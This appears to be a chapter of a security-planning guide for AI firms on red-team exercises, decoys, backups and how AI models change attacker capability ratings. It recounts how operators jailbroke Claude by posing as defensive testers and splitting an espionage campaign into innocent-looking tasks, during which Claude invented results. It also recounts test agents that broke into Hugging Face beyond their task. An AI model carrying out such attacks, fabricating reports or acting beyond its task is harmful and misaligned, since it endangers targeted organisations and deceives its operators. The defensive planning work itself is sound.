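In an ordinary penetration test, hired testers look for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), written mainly for large financial firms, describes a more demanding exercise that is not graded pass or fail. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm, and testers then copy those attackers' methods against its live systems. Only a small control team knows about the test, so the firm's defenders respond as they would to a real attack.

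Sherman's image recognition start-up could run a small version against the espionage firm in its register. It would give the testers written limits based on the firm's profile:

- two testers and four weeks
- any tool the firm could buy, rent or download, including AI models
- no software flaws that are still unknown to the public
- the maintenance contractor's login from the first day
- one goal, which is to copy out a dummy file the same size as the weights

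A real OC3 operation might have ten people and several months, so giving the testers a login makes up for some of the time they lack. They have a single goal because testers who can attack anything tend to report the easiest flaw, which may be on a path the firm has no reason to use. The dummy file also limits the damage. The ECB warns that tests on live systems can crash them or expose data, so someone at the start-up should be able to stop the exercise at once.

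If that costs too much, the staff can talk through an attack around a table. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018) recommends basing such wargame scenarios on threat models. The planner might announce that a stranger has been using the contractor's account since Tuesday, then ask who can close it and how long that would take. The discussion takes an afternoon, but it tests only what people believe about their controls.

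A success by the testers is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 70% chance that the controls would stop the firm. The testers fail 95% of the time if the controls would stop it, and half the time if they wouldn't, because four weeks is short. A failed attack should then raise the planner's confidence only to 82%, while a successful one should lower it to 19%.

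### What each result shows to be wrong

An exercise shows how much capability an attack path requires. If two testers with public tools get the dummy file within a week, an OC2 attacker could probably get the weights, even if the plan rates the path as requiring OC3. The exercise can't show whether the espionage firm has that capability. It also can't test the planner's judgment of what attackers want, because the planner chose the testers' goal.

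Evidence about the profiles themselves has to come from real events, and decoys and marked records are a low-effort way to collect it. The claims company could put fake versions of its weights, claim files and test cases in three separate folders that are equally easy to reach. An intruder who ignores the weights and opens the test cases is behaving as the fraud ring would. One opened file is weak evidence, since the intruder may just be browsing, but three visits to the same kind of file are stronger evidence.

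| Result | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| Testers within the firm's limits copy out the dummy file | The control, or the way staff set it up |
| A gang that the plan rates OC2 gets past a control that stopped OC3 testers | The capability rating |
| An intruder passes over the claim files and copies the test cases | The reading of intent, if the profile says extortion |
| A law firm looking for injury cases writes to an invented claimant | The actor list, which has no row for people who buy leaked claims |
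| A restored backup gives different answers from the original model | The backup, or the assumption that nobody could alter it |

The absence of alerts from a decoy is informative only if its alarm works. A colleague should open each decoy every few months without warning the security team, and the planner should record how long it takes for someone to call.

The recovery rehearsal described in the section on tampering should also check whether the backups are compromised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties and poisoned a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the activist back in. A drill that measures only recovery speed would miss this. Staff should restore the backups onto machines with no network connection and look for unfamiliar accounts and programs before reconnecting anything.

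### Whether exercises improve defence

There is little good evidence on how well security measures work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that measured their effects and noted that no authority ranks controls by effectiveness. The two measures that consistently came first were reducing the number of systems an attacker can reach and installing software updates promptly. An organisation that is behind on either should probably fix that before it pays for an elaborate exercise.

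NCC Group's *Spotlight on cyber security as a science* describes how the security firm released a modified version of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017, into a client's systems over eight months. The firm says this showed the client what worked and what didn't. That is believable, but NCC Group sold the service, and one client without a comparison can't show that the exercise reduced successful attacks.

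MITRE tests how well security products block adversaries and contain threats, and publishes the results without ranking the vendors. The results help a buyer choose a product but don't show whether the buyer has installed it properly.

A company can gather its own modest evidence of whether a change to a control helped by repeating the same exercise afterward. If testers succeeded in three days before the change and testers working under the same limits fail after four weeks, the change probably helped, though the second team may have been less skilled.

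### The GTG-1002 campaign

Even a careful exercise tests the plan against an actor as it was when the planner wrote the profile. AI has made capability ratings go out of date faster. The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

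Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

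Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's claims. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces that other defenders can search for in their own systems. One consultant's verdict was "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

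Critics are right that outsiders couldn't check the 80 to 90% figure for AI's share of the work, and Anthropic gains attention from a dramatic story. But the planner's conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share. If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, ten people can do what used to take 50 to 100. RAND's OC4 class of attackers has 100 people. If AI did only half the work, ten people could still do the work of 20.

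Anthropic's later reporting is easier to check. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several campaigns, and in July Microsoft had published its own account of the methods used in one of them.

### How quickly ratings age

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. It gives models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May.

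Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished one of these, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second, harder simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. An earlier version had not managed to finish the harder simulation, so a rating can become outdated without the release of a new model.

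These results are limited because AISI has only six long tasks, few human timings for them, and no active defenders in its simulated networks. AISI warns that the trend is neither a prediction nor a law. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

Given this trend, some review intervals look far too long. The ECB treats three years as the normal gap between its exercises because they are expensive. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in three years, about sixfold in one year, and by a little over half in three months. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more break-ins, but a capability rating from last year is not very reliable.

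Attackers also don't need the newest models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and no provider can ban the user. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability*.

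If that gap had held, an open model as good as April's Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against assuming this, since open models may not repeat such a large jump. Aspen Digital reports that Kimi K3, a stronger open model from July, still performed much worse than the newest closed models in a British and American evaluation.

### Re-rating an OC2 or OC3 actor

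An OC2 attacker, who had to work alone a year ago, can now use an AI model for part of the work. A long run on AISI's simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so an OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for more than 200 runs. GLM-5.2 gets stuck partway through that network, but the attacker can take over where it stops.

In a real case, the activist who poisoned the backups worked alone, using stolen access to AI models. This person broke into at least four websites through a previously unknown flaw and took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators who would once have attributed such an attack to a skilled team now have to give more weight to what the intruder took.

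Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An actor's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of its score. However, Anthropic devised the scores and chose accounts it had detailed records for, and better detection may explain some of the rise. Only 54 accounts used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, the kind of work most closely associated with high scores.

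To account for AI, the planner can use RAND's 2024 scores for the next class up, but only in the categories where AI plausibly raises an actor to that level. Moving every actor up a class would be an overreaction, because AI helps with software and with sorting through stolen data but can't bribe a guard or plant a device in a server room.

| RAND category | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | Use the next class's score? |
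|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Supply chain attacks | 2 | 4 | 5 | For software and online services, but not equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Human intelligence | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |

A planner might reasonably judge this differently. The largest change is for OC2 attackers who go through suppliers. At the start-up, testing the contractor's updates becomes more urgent, because a lone professional might now attempt what the plan expected only from the espionage firm.

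Bodeau and colleagues' Cyber Prep paper mentions organisations that "treat the past as predictive" when they rate an adversary. This was always risky, and cheap AI makes it hard to justify for any adversary limited mainly by a lack of technical skill.

Targeting can change just as suddenly. A Russian-speaking criminal group described in Anthropic's September report used to rob hotel booking and financial platforms. After it stole access keys from one AI vendor, it attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. A planner at any of those companies could have checked the group's history a week earlier and found only hotel and financial targets.

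### How far defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, with some advantages. The claims company can give a model its own source code, which an outsider usually can't see, and fix what the model finds before releasing the software. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws this way. Defenders with access to the best closed models also get a few months' head start, as long as open models lag behind.

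But engineers still have to repair the flaws that AI finds. If a model finds 60 flaws a month and engineers can repair 20, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and an attacker may find the same flaws. Companies that can install updates quickly will probably gain most, while a small company may gain mainly through suppliers that update quickly. Governments may be slower. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that could take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

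Defences that recognise known malicious software seem likely to lose the most value. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its programs, then rebuilt the ones that were detected. Slow human responses are also a weakness. In one criminal attack, the intruders went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that works only office hours could miss the entire attack. Deleting data and requiring two people to approve an export work just as well against a faster attacker.

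### AI agents as actors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for a reason no ordinary list of threat actors included. Planners can't predict every motive, so it makes more sense to list agents by what they can reach. Each row should show which data components the agent can read or change, where it can send data, and who can shut it down. The planner can write "unknown" under targeting intent.

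At the claims company, an agent that helps engineers clean training data might be able to read every claim file and open web pages. Testers can take over its account for a day and see what they could remove or alter. The decoy folders help here too, because an agent that opens one during an unrelated task has gone beyond its job, whatever the reason.

Outside agents require less change to the register. If a criminal directs an agent, the criminal is still the actor and the agent is part of their capability. If nobody directed the attack, the controls on the path have to work without assumptions about motive, which is another reason to maintain the baseline.

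### Events that reopen the plan

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review.

| Event | What to reconsider first |
|---|---|
| A new model or dataset | Who would want it, and where staff have put copies |
| Publication of the weights | Rows for theft, which no longer matter, and rows for people who want to study or fool the model, which matter more |
| A new supplier | What it can read or change, and which other customers might attract attackers to it |
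| A sanction or conflict | States' intent, and whether a government could now pressure a supplier |
| A breach at a similar company | Whether the same path exists here |
| A departure of someone with access | That person's accounts, and their downloads over the previous months |
| A much stronger AI model, especially an open one | Capability ratings for OC2 and OC3 actors |

The review for publication has to happen before the weights are released, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the claims company published its model, a fraud ring could test any number of invented claims on its own computers, where the company couldn't see the queries.

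Planners should respond within days to a breach at a similar company. When one group can try the same method on thirty companies in four days, planners who wait for the quarterly meeting may not learn of the method until it has worked on their own company. They should first check whether their company uses the same software and settings, and look into who was responsible later.

Closing a person's account on their last day is necessary, but it would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files well before he resigned.

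### A review record

Each control depends on an assumption that could stop being true. The review record lists that assumption, the person who has to check it and the date of the next check. The claims company's record might look like the following example, in which the results are invented.

| Control | Assumption it depends on | Owner | Latest result | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve any export of the weights | An attacker controls only one approver | Head of engineering | Testers with one engineer's login failed | April 2027 |
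| Old bank account numbers deleted | The labelling supplier has no forgotten copies | Data manager | Supplier confirmed in writing, but nobody has checked | February 2027 |
| API returns a decision instead of a score | A rival can't learn enough from decisions alone | Product manager | Untested | March 2027 |
| Offline backups | Nobody altered the data before it went offline | IT manager | Restored in 31 hours with matching signatures | June 2027 |
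| Staff check unusual key requests each morning | An intruder needs more than one night | Security lead | False: testers needed five hours | Now |

The last row is the most valuable because it shows what the company needs to change. The security lead could pay for a night watch, or have the system refuse unusual requests until someone arrives in the morning. The second choice is much cheaper, though an engineer fixing an urgent problem at midnight will sometimes have to wake a colleague.

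The owner should have the authority to change the control, and a successor has to take over when the owner leaves. If a review date passes without a check, the record should show the control as untested. Otherwise the control will look as reliable as those that somebody has tried to break.
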